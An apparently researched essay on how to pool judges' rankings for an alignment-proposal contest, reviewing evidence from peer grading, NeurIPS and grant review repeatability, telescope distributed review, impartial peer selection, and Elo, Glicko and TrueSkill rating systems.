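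A list of twenty that contains ten fakes also contains ten real students, some of whom may have had unusual opinions. When a judge's reliability is low, it is therefore better to read their comments than to discard their rankings. The fake graders also did little harm, since even 100 of them changed the accuracy of most methods only slightly compared with its normal variation. Finding careless judges may matter most as a deterrent, because people who expect their work to be checked have more reason to do it properly.

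### A course where no model beat the average

*Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015) had more data on each grader than either earlier study. Over a semester, 219 students at the University of Hamburg worked in 79 groups on 19 exercises. A teaching assistant and about six students graded each submission, and each student graded about 57 submissions in all. Tan and colleagues' correction for judges' scales gained little more than one percentage point on these grades.

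Sajjadi and colleagues fitted models of graders' harshness and reliability to each exercise separately and to the whole semester at once. They also tried the Borda count, the Mallows, Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce models, and methods that learned from some of the assistants' grades to predict the rest. No method improved satisfactorily on averaging the grades that students gave.

The same models had done very well on artificial data, where the model fitted to the whole semester needed only four grades per submission to match the average of nine. An organiser who had seen only the simulation might have expected to save more than half of the grading.

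Several obvious explanations don't work. The models had enough data, with 57 grades from each student. They also beat the average on artificial data that broke their assumptions, including a case where a fifth of the graders answered at random. Noise in the assistants' grades doesn't seem to be responsible either, because adding noise to the true grades in the simulation left the models well ahead.

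One likely reason is that there was little harshness to correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, only a few students graded more than 0.1 above or below their peers on average. But for more than half of the students, the difference from their peers varied from grade to grade with a standard deviation of at least 0.14. If harshness had a standard deviation of 0.05 across students, which would fit these figures, removing it perfectly would reduce the typical error of an average grade by only about 6%.

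The other reason is that many errors came from the student graders' lack of understanding. Some submissions received zero from the assistant and high marks from the students, typically because the solution was wrong and many graders had missed the mistake. No way of combining the grades can correct this. Submissions like these accounted for most of the error on the exercises that students found hardest to grade.

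Better students also gave somewhat lower grades, with a correlation of −0.22 between a student's own homework marks and the generosity of their grading. Sajjadi and colleagues attribute this to better students finding more of the flaws, and report that correcting for the difference as if it were harshness makes the grades less accurate. The same could happen with alignment proposals, because a judge who understands the subject well enough to spot fatal flaws will give low scores, and a harshness correction would remove some of the information in those scores.

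Ranking did badly in this course. On most exercises each student graded only two submissions, which gave one comparison per student, and the ranking methods were clearly less accurate than averaging the scores. They improved substantially when each student graded five. On two other exercises students gave only rankings, and accuracy was poor with every method. The Borda count did as well as the more complex models on one of these exercises and better on the other.

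Many students said they put less effort into ranking because they could produce an order quickly without looking at the details. Faster judging is one of the main arguments for rankings, but some of the time saved here seems to have come from less careful reading.

### When modelling the judges pays

Piech and colleagues' gains and the lack of any in Hamburg contradict each other less than they seem to. Piech and colleagues measured success against the student consensus, so a mistake that most students made became part of the "truth" and could not count against the model. Even their simplest model also pulls every score towards the class average, which a median does not do, and this may explain some of the improvement they attribute to correcting bias.

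The courses also differed in subject. Sajjadi and colleagues suggest that peer grading may work better where grading is a matter of taste than where it requires understanding. Judging alignment proposals takes a good deal of both, but the serious errors are failures of understanding.

With thirteen or twenty-four readers per proposal, much of the harshness averages out without any correction. Panels with few readers per proposal have more to gain from correction, but their judges have often read too few proposals for it to work well.

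Weighting judges by reliability has helped little or made results worse. It gave Piech and colleagues almost no improvement. Raman and Joachims got better results from Piech and colleagues' model when they gave all graders the same reliability. In Hamburg, adding reliabilities to the ranking methods increased the share of wrongly ordered pairs by one to three percentage points on most exercises. An organiser would probably do better to weight all judges equally and use the reliabilities only to decide which judges' work to check.

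Improving the judging looks more promising. Kulkarni and colleagues ran an experiment with 756 students, telling some of them whether they had graded the previous assignment too high, too low or about right. The difference between peer and staff grades was 6.77% with this feedback and 7.74% without it. Grading error also fell from 12.4% to 9.9% after the team rewrote unclear parts of the rubrics, but this compares two runs of the course, so other changes may have contributed.

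*Scaling Success* (2025), a systematic review of peer grading, recommends that when few earlier grades are available, graders first calibrate by practising on work whose correct grade is known. In one study it describes, ten staff-graded submissions were enough for the estimates to settle in a class of 1,000. In another, software calculated the true scores of programming exercises by running test cases, and calibration against those scores reduced grading error by up to 83%.

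An organiser could train judges on old alignment proposals whose flaws are now known. That would help if new proposals tend to fail in similar ways, but it might make judges overconfident if they don't.

### Judges who compete with the people they rank

The builder/breaker tournament's author was right to worry that contestants who judge one another would rank strong rivals low. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) cites a controlled experiment by Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing, which found that people do this when they compete with those they assess.

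A rule is impartial, or strategyproof, if no judge's ranking can affect the place of that judge's own entry. The standard way to achieve this is to split the contestants into two groups. Each group judges only the other group's entries, and the organiser ranks each group's entries separately. Nobody competes with an entry that they judge, so ranking it low gains them nothing.

Caspar Oesterheld recommends the same split for tournaments between game-playing programs in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. He warns that the incentive returns if outsiders merge the two lists and treat the top scorer overall as the real winner. A funder who publishes pooled scores for both groups would encourage outsiders to do this.

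The drawback of the split is that no judge compares entries from different groups. If a funder splits 100 proposals at random and funds the best five in each half, one half may contain seven of the true top ten. Even with perfect judges, the funder would pick only 8.8 of the top ten on average. The proposals funded by luck would usually be nearly as good as those they displaced, so the loss in quality would be smaller than the 8.8 figure suggests.

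Splitting can also separate proposals from the people best qualified to judge them. Dhull and colleagues measured this on papers from the 2018 ICLR conference, using match scores for how well each reviewer's expertise fit each paper. A random split lost 16.8% of the total match score, and a split chosen to keep good matches lost 11.7%. Removing the 53 reviewers who had written more than three papers reduced the loss to 8.9%.

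Prolific authors make it difficult to form separate groups because co-authors must be in the same group, and so must their other co-authors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues traced these links among the 489 papers submitted to ICLR in 2017 in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*. The largest linked cluster contained 133 papers. Removing about 7% of the authors from the pool of reviewers reduced the largest cluster to eight papers. Alignment may be harder to divide because many of its experts work for a few organisations. If an organiser treats colleagues as having a conflict of interest, most of the field could end up in one cluster.

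Xu and colleagues' method ranks the two groups separately and then interleaves the lists, which assumes that the groups are about equally strong. They suspect that some such separation is unavoidable. If the papers fall into two sets, and every reviewer who has read papers from both prefers those in the first, a sensible ranking should place the first set above the second. Xu and colleagues conjecture that no rule can always do this and also resist manipulation when chains of shared reviewers connect all the papers, but they prove it only for a small case with three reviewers. If the conjecture is right, an organiser who lets contestants judge has to give up the connected comparison graph that accurate pooling requires, resistance to manipulation, or respect for unanimous preferences.

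Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, prove a different kind of limit for groups in which everyone ranks everyone, themselves included. They construct rankings whose Borda totals are so close that one person's own ranking decides whether that person comes first or last. An impartial rule has to ignore that ranking when it places the person, so in at least one of the two cases it will misplace them by more than a third of the list at least half the time.

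Such near-perfect ties are rare in practice, so Kahng and colleagues require only that a rule place each person where a standard method would have put them if the rankings had been slightly different. One of their rules draws a random committee, whose members rank everyone else. Each committee member's own place depends only on the other members, and the rule reserves certain positions for each member so that no two people get the same one. In experiments, the results of their impartial rules agreed with the individual rankings almost as well as the Kemeny consensus did.

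Another option is to let the number of winners vary. *PeerNomination* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) evaluates each proposal separately. Suppose there are 120 contestants, about 25 should win, and each judges nine proposals. On average, 25/120 × 9, or about 1.9, of a judge's nine proposals should win, so each judge nominates their first choice, and their second choice counts with a probability of nearly 90%. A proposal wins if most of its nine judges nominate it. Judges cannot help their own proposals by marking down others because the proposals do not compete for a fixed number of places. With a small adjustment to the quota, the rule is meant to select 25 winners on average, but a funder with money for exactly 25 may get more or fewer.

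Lev and colleagues then give less weight to judges whose nominations differ from those of others who read the same proposals. This creates a new way to cheat. If Ann judges Ben's proposal and both judge Carol's, Ben can disagree with Ann about Carol's proposal to make Ann look unreliable and reduce her influence on his own result. Lev and colleagues prevent this by assigning proposals so that two people never judge the same proposal if one of them is also judging the other's.

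In their simulations, the weights reduced the number of correct selections by about 4% when all judges were accurate. When only a fifth of the judges were accurate and the others ranked at random, the weighted version found more than twice as many of the deserving proposals as the unweighted one. When 40% of judges tended to rank proposals in reverse order, it found 34% more than a leading impartial rule that fixes the number of winners. Once such judges are in the majority, they receive the higher weights.

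## Repeated panels: NeurIPS papers, grants and telescope proposals

Unlike coursework, a new conference paper or grant application can't be graded against a known standard of correctness. Researchers therefore check the reviewing of such work by giving the same work to two independent panels and measuring how closely the results match.

The match between panels, or repeatability, limits their accuracy. If two similar panels' scores have a correlation of R, the correlation between either panel's scores and true quality can be at most √R, because the part of a score that a second panel doesn't reproduce is noise. With R = 0.55, the limit is 0.74, but the actual correlation could be anything below that. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references, which would agree perfectly but still make bad decisions.

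Two panels can agree because they share a bias. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which researchers padded ten reviews with copied abstracts and repeated instructions. One group of evaluators rated the padded versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, while a second group rated the originals 3.73. Two panels with this bias would agree that the padded reviews were better.

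### Two experiments at NeurIPS

Cortes and Lawrence were the programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 |

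The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That figure is imprecise because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted.

The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment on 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

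The apparent improvement on 2014 probably comes from how the chairs counted withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and the chairs treated all of these as agreements to get 23.0%. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014. Annual submissions had grown more than fivefold in the meantime, with no sign that this made the decisions noisier.

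Some of the splits were close calls rather than real disputes. The area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, could mark a decision as one that might go either way. Counting those cases as agreements lowers the share of split papers from 23.0% to 16.0%. When the programme chairs later showed area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews of split papers, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%. But on 24 papers both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous panel of three or four can easily be unrepresentative.

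Some authors may have increased the disagreement by replying only to the committee that had given their paper higher scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 50 such papers.

For alignment proposals, the most worrying splits are those in which one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. The 2021 conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. The chairs rejected four papers on those grounds, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal. Averaging the committees' scores would have hidden such flaws, because a high score from reviewers who missed a flaw offsets a low score from those who found it.

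### Choosing the very best

NeurIPS picks a small top tier of accepted papers for talks and "spotlights". In 2021 one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for this tier and the other recommended 25, with only 3 in common. Random picks would have had about one in common. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee recommended for the top tier, the other committee rejected 26 outright.

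Low overlap at the top is partly unavoidable. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If the scores follow a bell curve, this correlation predicts how many of one committee's selections the other would repeat:

| Share selected | Repeated by a second committee | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 70% | 50% |
| Top 23% | 51% | 23% |
| Top 3% | 26% | 3% |

Papers with extremely high scores have usually been lucky as well as good, and the luck doesn't carry over to a second committee. The prediction for the top 23% is very close to the actual result. For the top 3%, it is about seven papers chosen by both committees, but there were three. These numbers are small, and the choice of talks also depended on other considerations, such as how many people a paper would interest.

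A score near the top is still informative, since 26% is more than eight times the chance rate. But if a funder picks a single winner, a second panel would probably pick a different one. Dropping the weakest half of the proposals is much safer.

### How much of a score comes from the paper

Besides the variances of 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for personal taste and carelessness, Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 scores has a variance of 1.28 for whatever reviewers of the same paper share. They call this quality, although it would also include any shared bias. The expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper is therefore

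1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27) = 0.46.

Researchers usually call this number the reliability of a single review. "Repeatability" is a clearer name here, because the number describes reviews in general, while some models fit a separate reliability for each judge. Removing harshness completely would raise repeatability only to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50.

Cortes and Lawrence then compare this 0.50 with the observed correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.55, and call the two consistent. This step appears to be a mistake. The 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers, but each committee had at least three reviewers per paper. Averaging three scores divides the variance of taste and carelessness by three, so the committees' averages should have had a correlation of

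1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75.

The observed 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, so it is about three standard errors too low. The same discrepancy appears in a simulation in the paper that does average three reviewers. It predicts that a second committee would accept about 63% of the first committee's papers, but the actual second committee accepted about half. Cortes and Lawrence point out that this difference is within the margin of error for so few accepted papers. The 2021 experiment had five times as many papers and a correlation of only 0.586, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

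A correlation of 0.55 between committee averages of three reviews implies a lower correlation, 0.29, between individual reviewers. Huang does the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers per paper, or 0.32 if it had three.

Both results can hold only if reviewers on the same committee agreed with one another more than with reviewers on the other committee. One likely reason is that they read one another's reviews and discussed the paper before settling on final scores. The fitted model would count the resulting agreement as quality. Huang cites evidence from the ICLR conference that reviewers' disagreement falls by 9–10% after authors reply to the reviews. In 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between committees, from 0.575 to 0.586.

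However, a 10% fall in disagreement would explain only part of the gap, because it would lower the expected correlation only from 0.75 to about 0.7. Perhaps some area chairs chose reviewers who thought alike, or influenced the discussion themselves, but neither experiment tested this.

Whatever its cause, the gap affects how much a larger panel can help. If all of it comes from agreement peculiar to one committee, only about 0.94 of the 1.28 is common to both committees. Even with unlimited reviewers on each, their average scores would correlate at 0.94 / 1.28 = 0.73. Error bars estimated from the agreement among judges who have talked to one another will be too narrow. It is safer to collect every ranking before any discussion and to measure repeatability between judges who have had no contact.

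### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked the papers' citation counts. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. They also found later versions of 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones.

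Selection accounts for some of this difference. Nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If the correlation across all submissions were 0.3 and the conference had accepted exactly the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.23 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The figure for rejected papers matches the data, but the figure for accepted papers is about two standard errors above the observed 0.05. Scores therefore probably did predict citations less well among accepted papers, although the evidence is weaker than it appears from the raw comparison.

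Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than the reviewers' scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations. If so, citations partly reflect clear writing, which makes them a questionable measure of true quality.

The results for grants are more favourable. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents an analysis of more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Better review scores were consistently associated with better outcomes, measured by publications, citations and patents. All of these projects had won funding, so the scores distinguished among successful applications. A sample this large can also reveal associations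 too weak to detect among 414 papers.

An alignment proposal has no obvious equivalent of a patent. Citations would show whether other researchers found a proposal useful or interesting, but researchers across a whole field can cite a proposal heavily because they share its mistaken assumption.

### Newer estimates from conference reviews

Duplicating reviews takes a lot of work, so Huang (October 2026) used ordinary reviews to estimate reviewer noise. The study covers 134,912 reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. Huang fitted a model of paper quality and reviewer noise to the scores, then simulated sending each paper to two committees. With the number of reviewers that ICLR used, the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. For the 2025 conference, disagreement fell from 30% with two reviewers per paper to 24% with four.

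These estimates are probably too low. When Huang applied the method to the conditions of the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with four reviewers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%. The model also counts agreement produced by discussion as quality, which could also explain the difference.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, measured agreement on pairs of papers, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took one reviewer's score for each of two papers, noted which paper scored higher, and checked whether scores from two other reviewers put the same paper ahead. They did 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

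An agreement rate can be converted into a correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and single reviews have a repeatability of r, then

agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

with the angle in radians. A rate of 61% corresponds to r = 0.34, slightly above the figures implied by the two NeurIPS experiments.

A 61% agreement rate understates how reliable individual reviewers are, because both reviewers in each comparison are noisy. Replacing r with √r in the formula shows that one reviewer would agree with a very large panel 70% of the time. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked the papers they had written together.

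Scores from different fields may not be comparable either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared acceptance rates among papers with the same average score. Among papers scoring about 5, the five topics with the highest rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%.

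That eightfold ratio exaggerates the usual difference. It compares the extremes of 55 topics. With about 80 papers in each, chance alone would produce averages of roughly 39% and 20% at the extremes. The ratio also combines six years in which the standard for acceptance changed. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues can't tell which topics, if any, the conference treated unfairly. Reviewers in one field may score more harshly than those in another, or area chairs may know something about a paper that its score doesn't reflect. If a whole field scores harshly, that is another reason for an alignment contest to have some judges read proposals from more than one field.

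### Grant panels

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result on grants. They replicated the NIH's review process, had several reviewers rate the same applications, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewers than on the proposed research. Reviewers also showed no agreement on how to translate a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a rating.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that a repeatability of zero in such a study doesn't mean peer review is arbitrary. The applications were all of high quality, which left reviewers few real differences to agree about. In two sets of grant reviews that covered the full range of quality, repeatability was above 0.6, but it often fell to zero when they looked only at the best applications.

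If NeurIPS reviewers saw only the best quarter of papers, the variance of quality would fall from 1.28 to about 0.30. With the same reviewers and no harshness, the repeatability of one review would fall from 0.50 to 0.19. The organiser of an alignment contest should therefore expect judges to disagree much more about a shortlist than about the full set of entries, even if they judge both with equal care.

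In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations…*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2020) used data from an experiment involving 412 scientists to study how large a panel an NIH grant application needs. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Depending on the funder, the repeatability of one review was between 0.18 and 0.29. The average of an application's three to five reviews had a repeatability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

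Reviewers' scores can be further apart at one funder than at another and still be more repeatable. At the Kavli Trust, one of the four funders, reviewers' scores were on average 1.00 point away from an application's mean on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.54 at the Foundation Dam. Yet a single review had a repeatability of 0.26 at Kavli and 0.18 at Dam, because the scores of Kavli's applications were spread about twice as widely.

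This may help explain an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who assessed each application for these European research grants. The study suggests they agreed partly because the applications were generally strong. Reviewers who give nearly every application a high score will have similar scores, but those scores may do little to show which applications are better.

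Hesselberg and colleagues also found that only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues, so removing unusual reviewers would do little to reduce it. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. The specialists may have received the most complex applications, or they may have noticed problems on which well-informed people differ. Recruiting more expert judges for alignment proposals could therefore improve the judging while lowering the agreement rate.

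The Marie Curie study cites earlier research which found that discussion brings a panel's members closer to agreement without making their final score more reliable. Pier (2017) studied how this happens by giving the same applications to several panels and videotaping the meetings. Members' discussions of how to use the rating scale affected how much scores varied within and between panels. If a panel's members agree on what deserves a 3, their scores will become more consistent, but another panel may agree on a different standard.

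### Applicants who rank one another's telescope proposals

Astronomers compete for time on large telescopes by submitting proposals, and a panel traditionally reads them all. *Peer-review under review* (Patat, 2018) analysed about 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which more than 500 referees had graded. On average, a third of the proposals in one referee's top quarter were also in another referee's top quarter, compared with the quarter expected by chance. If grades follow a bell curve, this overlap corresponds to a repeatability of about 0.20.

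In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed replacing the panel with the applicants. Each applicant ranks a few of the other proposals, and the organisers combine the partial rankings, as in an alignment contest whose contestants judge one another. Merrifield and Saari accepted that this kind of review has no objective right answer.

The scheme moves an applicant's own proposal up or down according to how closely their ranking matches the combined one. This encourages careful reading, but it also penalises an applicant who is the only one to notice a flaw. Steppi, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation Study on a New Peer Review Approach*, found that having each applicant review five to nine proposals gave a good balance between accuracy and workload. In their simulations, accuracy also improved when the organisers balanced how often each pair of proposals went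 to the same reviewer.

*The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes an early trial in which applicants whose proposals were already before the regular committee volunteered to rank one another's. The applicants' rankings were somewhat correlated with the committee's, and the two agreed about the weakest proposals. The trial couldn't test agreement about the strongest, because the committee's favourites did not take part. One applicant had declined because they expected to get telescope time anyway. The review form had a checkbox for a "fatal flaw", which would also suit alignment proposals because it records a serious objection that an average score could hide.

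Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, ran a larger trial at ESO. They recruited 172 applicants, and each proposal went to eight of them as well as to the regular committee. The team repeatedly drew two separate groups of three reviewers for the same proposal and compared their average grades. About 40% of the proposals in one group's top quarter were also in the other's, and about 10% were in the other's bottom quarter. Groups of three from the regular committee, grading before its meeting, had shown the same level of agreement. The applicants' grades were thus about as repeatable as the committee's, though the two systems did not necessarily favour the same proposals.

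The largest test is at ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile. In 2021 it became the first observatory to award most of its observing time through distributed peer review. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer and Corvillón, 2022) reports that more than 1,000 reviewers ranked 1,497 proposals that year, and that about 90% of the assignments matched the reviewer's expertise. Each reviewer ranks ten proposals, and if they don't finish, ALMA rejects the proposal of the applicant they represent.

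*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares five rounds of distributed review with eight earlier rounds of panel review, covering more than 20,000 proposals. When two reviewers supplied by applicants had read the same pair of proposals, they agreed on which was better 56–57% of the time. Members of the old panels agreed at the same rate before they met. Agreement barely varied with seniority, staying between 55.7% and 56.9% for every combination of students and more senior astronomers.

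About 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from their ten reviewers. If reviewers had ranked at random, this would have happened to 41%.

After the old panels met, the agreement rate among their members rose to 63–71%, even though ALMA had already removed many of the weakest proposals, which should have made agreement harder. This doesn't show that the meetings made the results more repeatable, because the members had all heard the same discussion and ALMA didn't send the same proposals to a second panel. The comparison between the old and new systems is also weaker because ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it introduced the new system.

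The bell-curve formula puts these fields on a common scale:

| Work under review | Repeatability of one review | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope proposals, ALMA | 0.19–0.22 | 56–57% |
| Telescope proposals, ESO | 0.20 | 56% |
| Norwegian grants | 0.18–0.29 | 56–59% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 and 2021 | 0.26–0.32 | 58–60% |
| Papers at 46 conferences | 0.34 | 61% |

ALMA's rates exclude reviewer harshness, because each reviewer compares both proposals, while the figures for grants and the 46 conferences include it. Treating harshness the same way in all three would change the figures slightly.

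Pooling improves considerably on these rates if the reviewers' errors are independent. With a repeatability of 0.20 for one review, two separate groups of ten reviewers would agree on 75% of pairs, and each group would agree with a very large panel on 82%. With groups of three, the figures fall to 64% and 73%. If judges of alignment proposals are about as consistent as astronomers, a contest with three readers per proposal would order more than a quarter of pairs differently from the field as a whole. This estimate does not include mistakes that the whole field shares.

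## Deployed rating systems: chess, online games and AI leaderboards

Chess organisers can check their ratings against new results every weekend, because a rating is a forecast of the next game, whereas funders and conference chairs rarely learn whether their scores were right. Otherwise, chess organisers face much the same problem as an alignment contest. According to Ghita's *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, the list kept by FIDE, the world chess federation, had 528,064 players in December 2025. Most of them will never play each other, and some face much stronger opponents than others, so a player's percentage of wins is a poor measure of skill.

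### Elo ratings

FIDE adopted Arpad Elo's system in 1970. In its usual modern form it is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. With 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. One unit on the Bradley–Terry scale is about 174 rating points. After the game, A's rating changes according to

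new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where S is the actual score and K sets how far one game can move a rating.

A player rated 1600 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76 against one rated 1400. With K = 20, the higher-rated player gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 5.2 for a draw or 15.2 for a defeat. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction, so a player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

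Elo's method never revises earlier rating changes. If the player rated 1400 later turns out to be as strong as a typical 1800, the opponent who lost 15.2 points to that player does not get them back. Coulom's Whole-History Rating refits all the games together, and it predicted results better than Elo and its main successors. An alignment contest has few enough rankings to refit all of them in moments, so its organiser has no reason to update scores one match at a time.

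### Adding uncertainty: Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo treats a rating based on five games as being as precise as one based on five hundred. Glickman calls this Elo's fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000). He had already addressed it in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (1999) with the Glicko system, which gives each player a second number, the rating deviation, that expresses uncertainty about the player's strength as a standard deviation.

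Suppose a newcomer rated 1400, with the usual starting deviation of 350, beats an established player rated 1600 whose deviation is 50. Elo with K = 20 would move both ratings by 15.2 points. Glicko raises the newcomer by about 305 points and lowers the established player by about 6.5, because one game adds much more to what is known about a newcomer than about a player with a long record. The newcomer's deviation also falls, from 350 to about 266.

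Both systems handle two players at a time. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a system that Microsoft built for Xbox games, some of which have eight players competing at once. It learns from their finishing order, which is a partial ranking. Each player's skill has an estimate μ, which starts at 25, and an uncertainty σ, which starts at 8.33. TrueSkill extends Thurstone's model to several players, and the random error in each performance has a standard deviation β of 4.17. After each game, the system calculates which skills would make the observed order likely.

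For two players and no draws, *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) gives the update for the winner:

new μ = μ + (σ²/c) × N(t) / Φ(t),

where c² = 2β² + σ² + (the loser's σ)², t is the winner's lead in μ before the game divided by c, N is the height of the bell curve and Φ the area to its left. A game between two newcomers moves them to about 29.2 and 20.8. If three newcomers play, the estimates become about 31.3, 25 and 18.7. The player in the middle hasn't moved, but that estimate is now the most precise of the three, because the game limits it from above and below.

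Xbox leaderboards show μ − 3σ, a player's estimated skill minus three standard deviations, so nobody reaches the top through a few lucky games. A funder might use the same rule for final awards. It would be a bad rule for choosing which proposals get a second round of reading, because it ranks proposals with few readers lower, and those are the ones we would learn most about from more reading.

People have also used TrueSkill where there is no game result to record. *BEDD* (2023) applies it to people's judgments of which AI agent did better at loosely defined tasks in Minecraft. *BEDD* uses TrueSkill rather than Elo because TrueSkill can compare more than two agents at once and tracks uncertainty.

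### How well ratings predict, and how soon

Herbrich and colleagues compared Elo and TrueSkill on thousands of games of Halo 2. In one-on-one games, Elo predicted the wrong order for 33.2% of opponents and TrueSkill for 32.4%. In eight-player games the error rates were 32.1% and 30.8%, and in games between small teams Elo was slightly more accurate. These rates look high partly because online games match players of similar skill, which makes the results hard to predict. Herbrich and colleagues therefore also tested each system on the fifth of the games that the other rated as closest. In one-on-one games, TrueSkill got 30.8% of its test set wrong and Elo got 40.6% wrong. *Skill Issues* (2024) cites an analysis in which TrueSkill correctly predicted 62% of matches in the team shooter Counter-Strike.

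Chess organisers traditionally treat an Elo rating as provisional for a player's first 20 or so games. In eight-player Halo, TrueSkill needed about ten games to settle the ratings of two of the best players, and Herbrich and colleagues estimate the theoretical minimum at about five. But each Halo game compares a player with seven others, so ten games give 70 comparisons per player.

Ranking proposals also requires a minimum number of comparisons. A hundred proposals can be ordered in about 2^525 ways, while a ranking of three has only six possible outcomes. Even judges who never made a mistake would need to rank at least 203 batches of three to determine the full order, which means reading each proposal about six times on average.

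### Pools that seldom meet

The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 200 points above an opponent will score 76%. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) found that such players scored 68% over five years of FIDE games, which is what the formula predicts for a lead of about 131 points. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the differences in rating.

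Sonas blames rating deflation mainly on the formula for newcomers' first ratings. Many young players started too low and took points from established opponents, who then became underrated and took points from others. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the scale by giving about 400 points to players rated 1000, about 200 to those rated 1500 and none to those rated 2000. Ghita, writing as vladchess, reported in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that ratings kept deflating afterwards.

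Noise probably accounts for some of the exaggeration too. When two players are rated 200 points apart, the higher-rated one has on average had better luck, which won't carry over to later games. Noise also exaggerates the differences between proposals' pooled scores unless a prior shrinks those differences.

Ratings also become less comparable between countries. When two Austrians play, points pass from one to the other and the Austrian average doesn't change, so only games against foreigners can show that the average is wrong. Ghita reports that over 80% of FIDE games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. In nearly 200,000 games between federations, Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings and Chinese players 100 points above, while Swiss and Austrian players performed 64 points below. A Vietnamese player should therefore score about 72% against an Austrian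 with the same rating.

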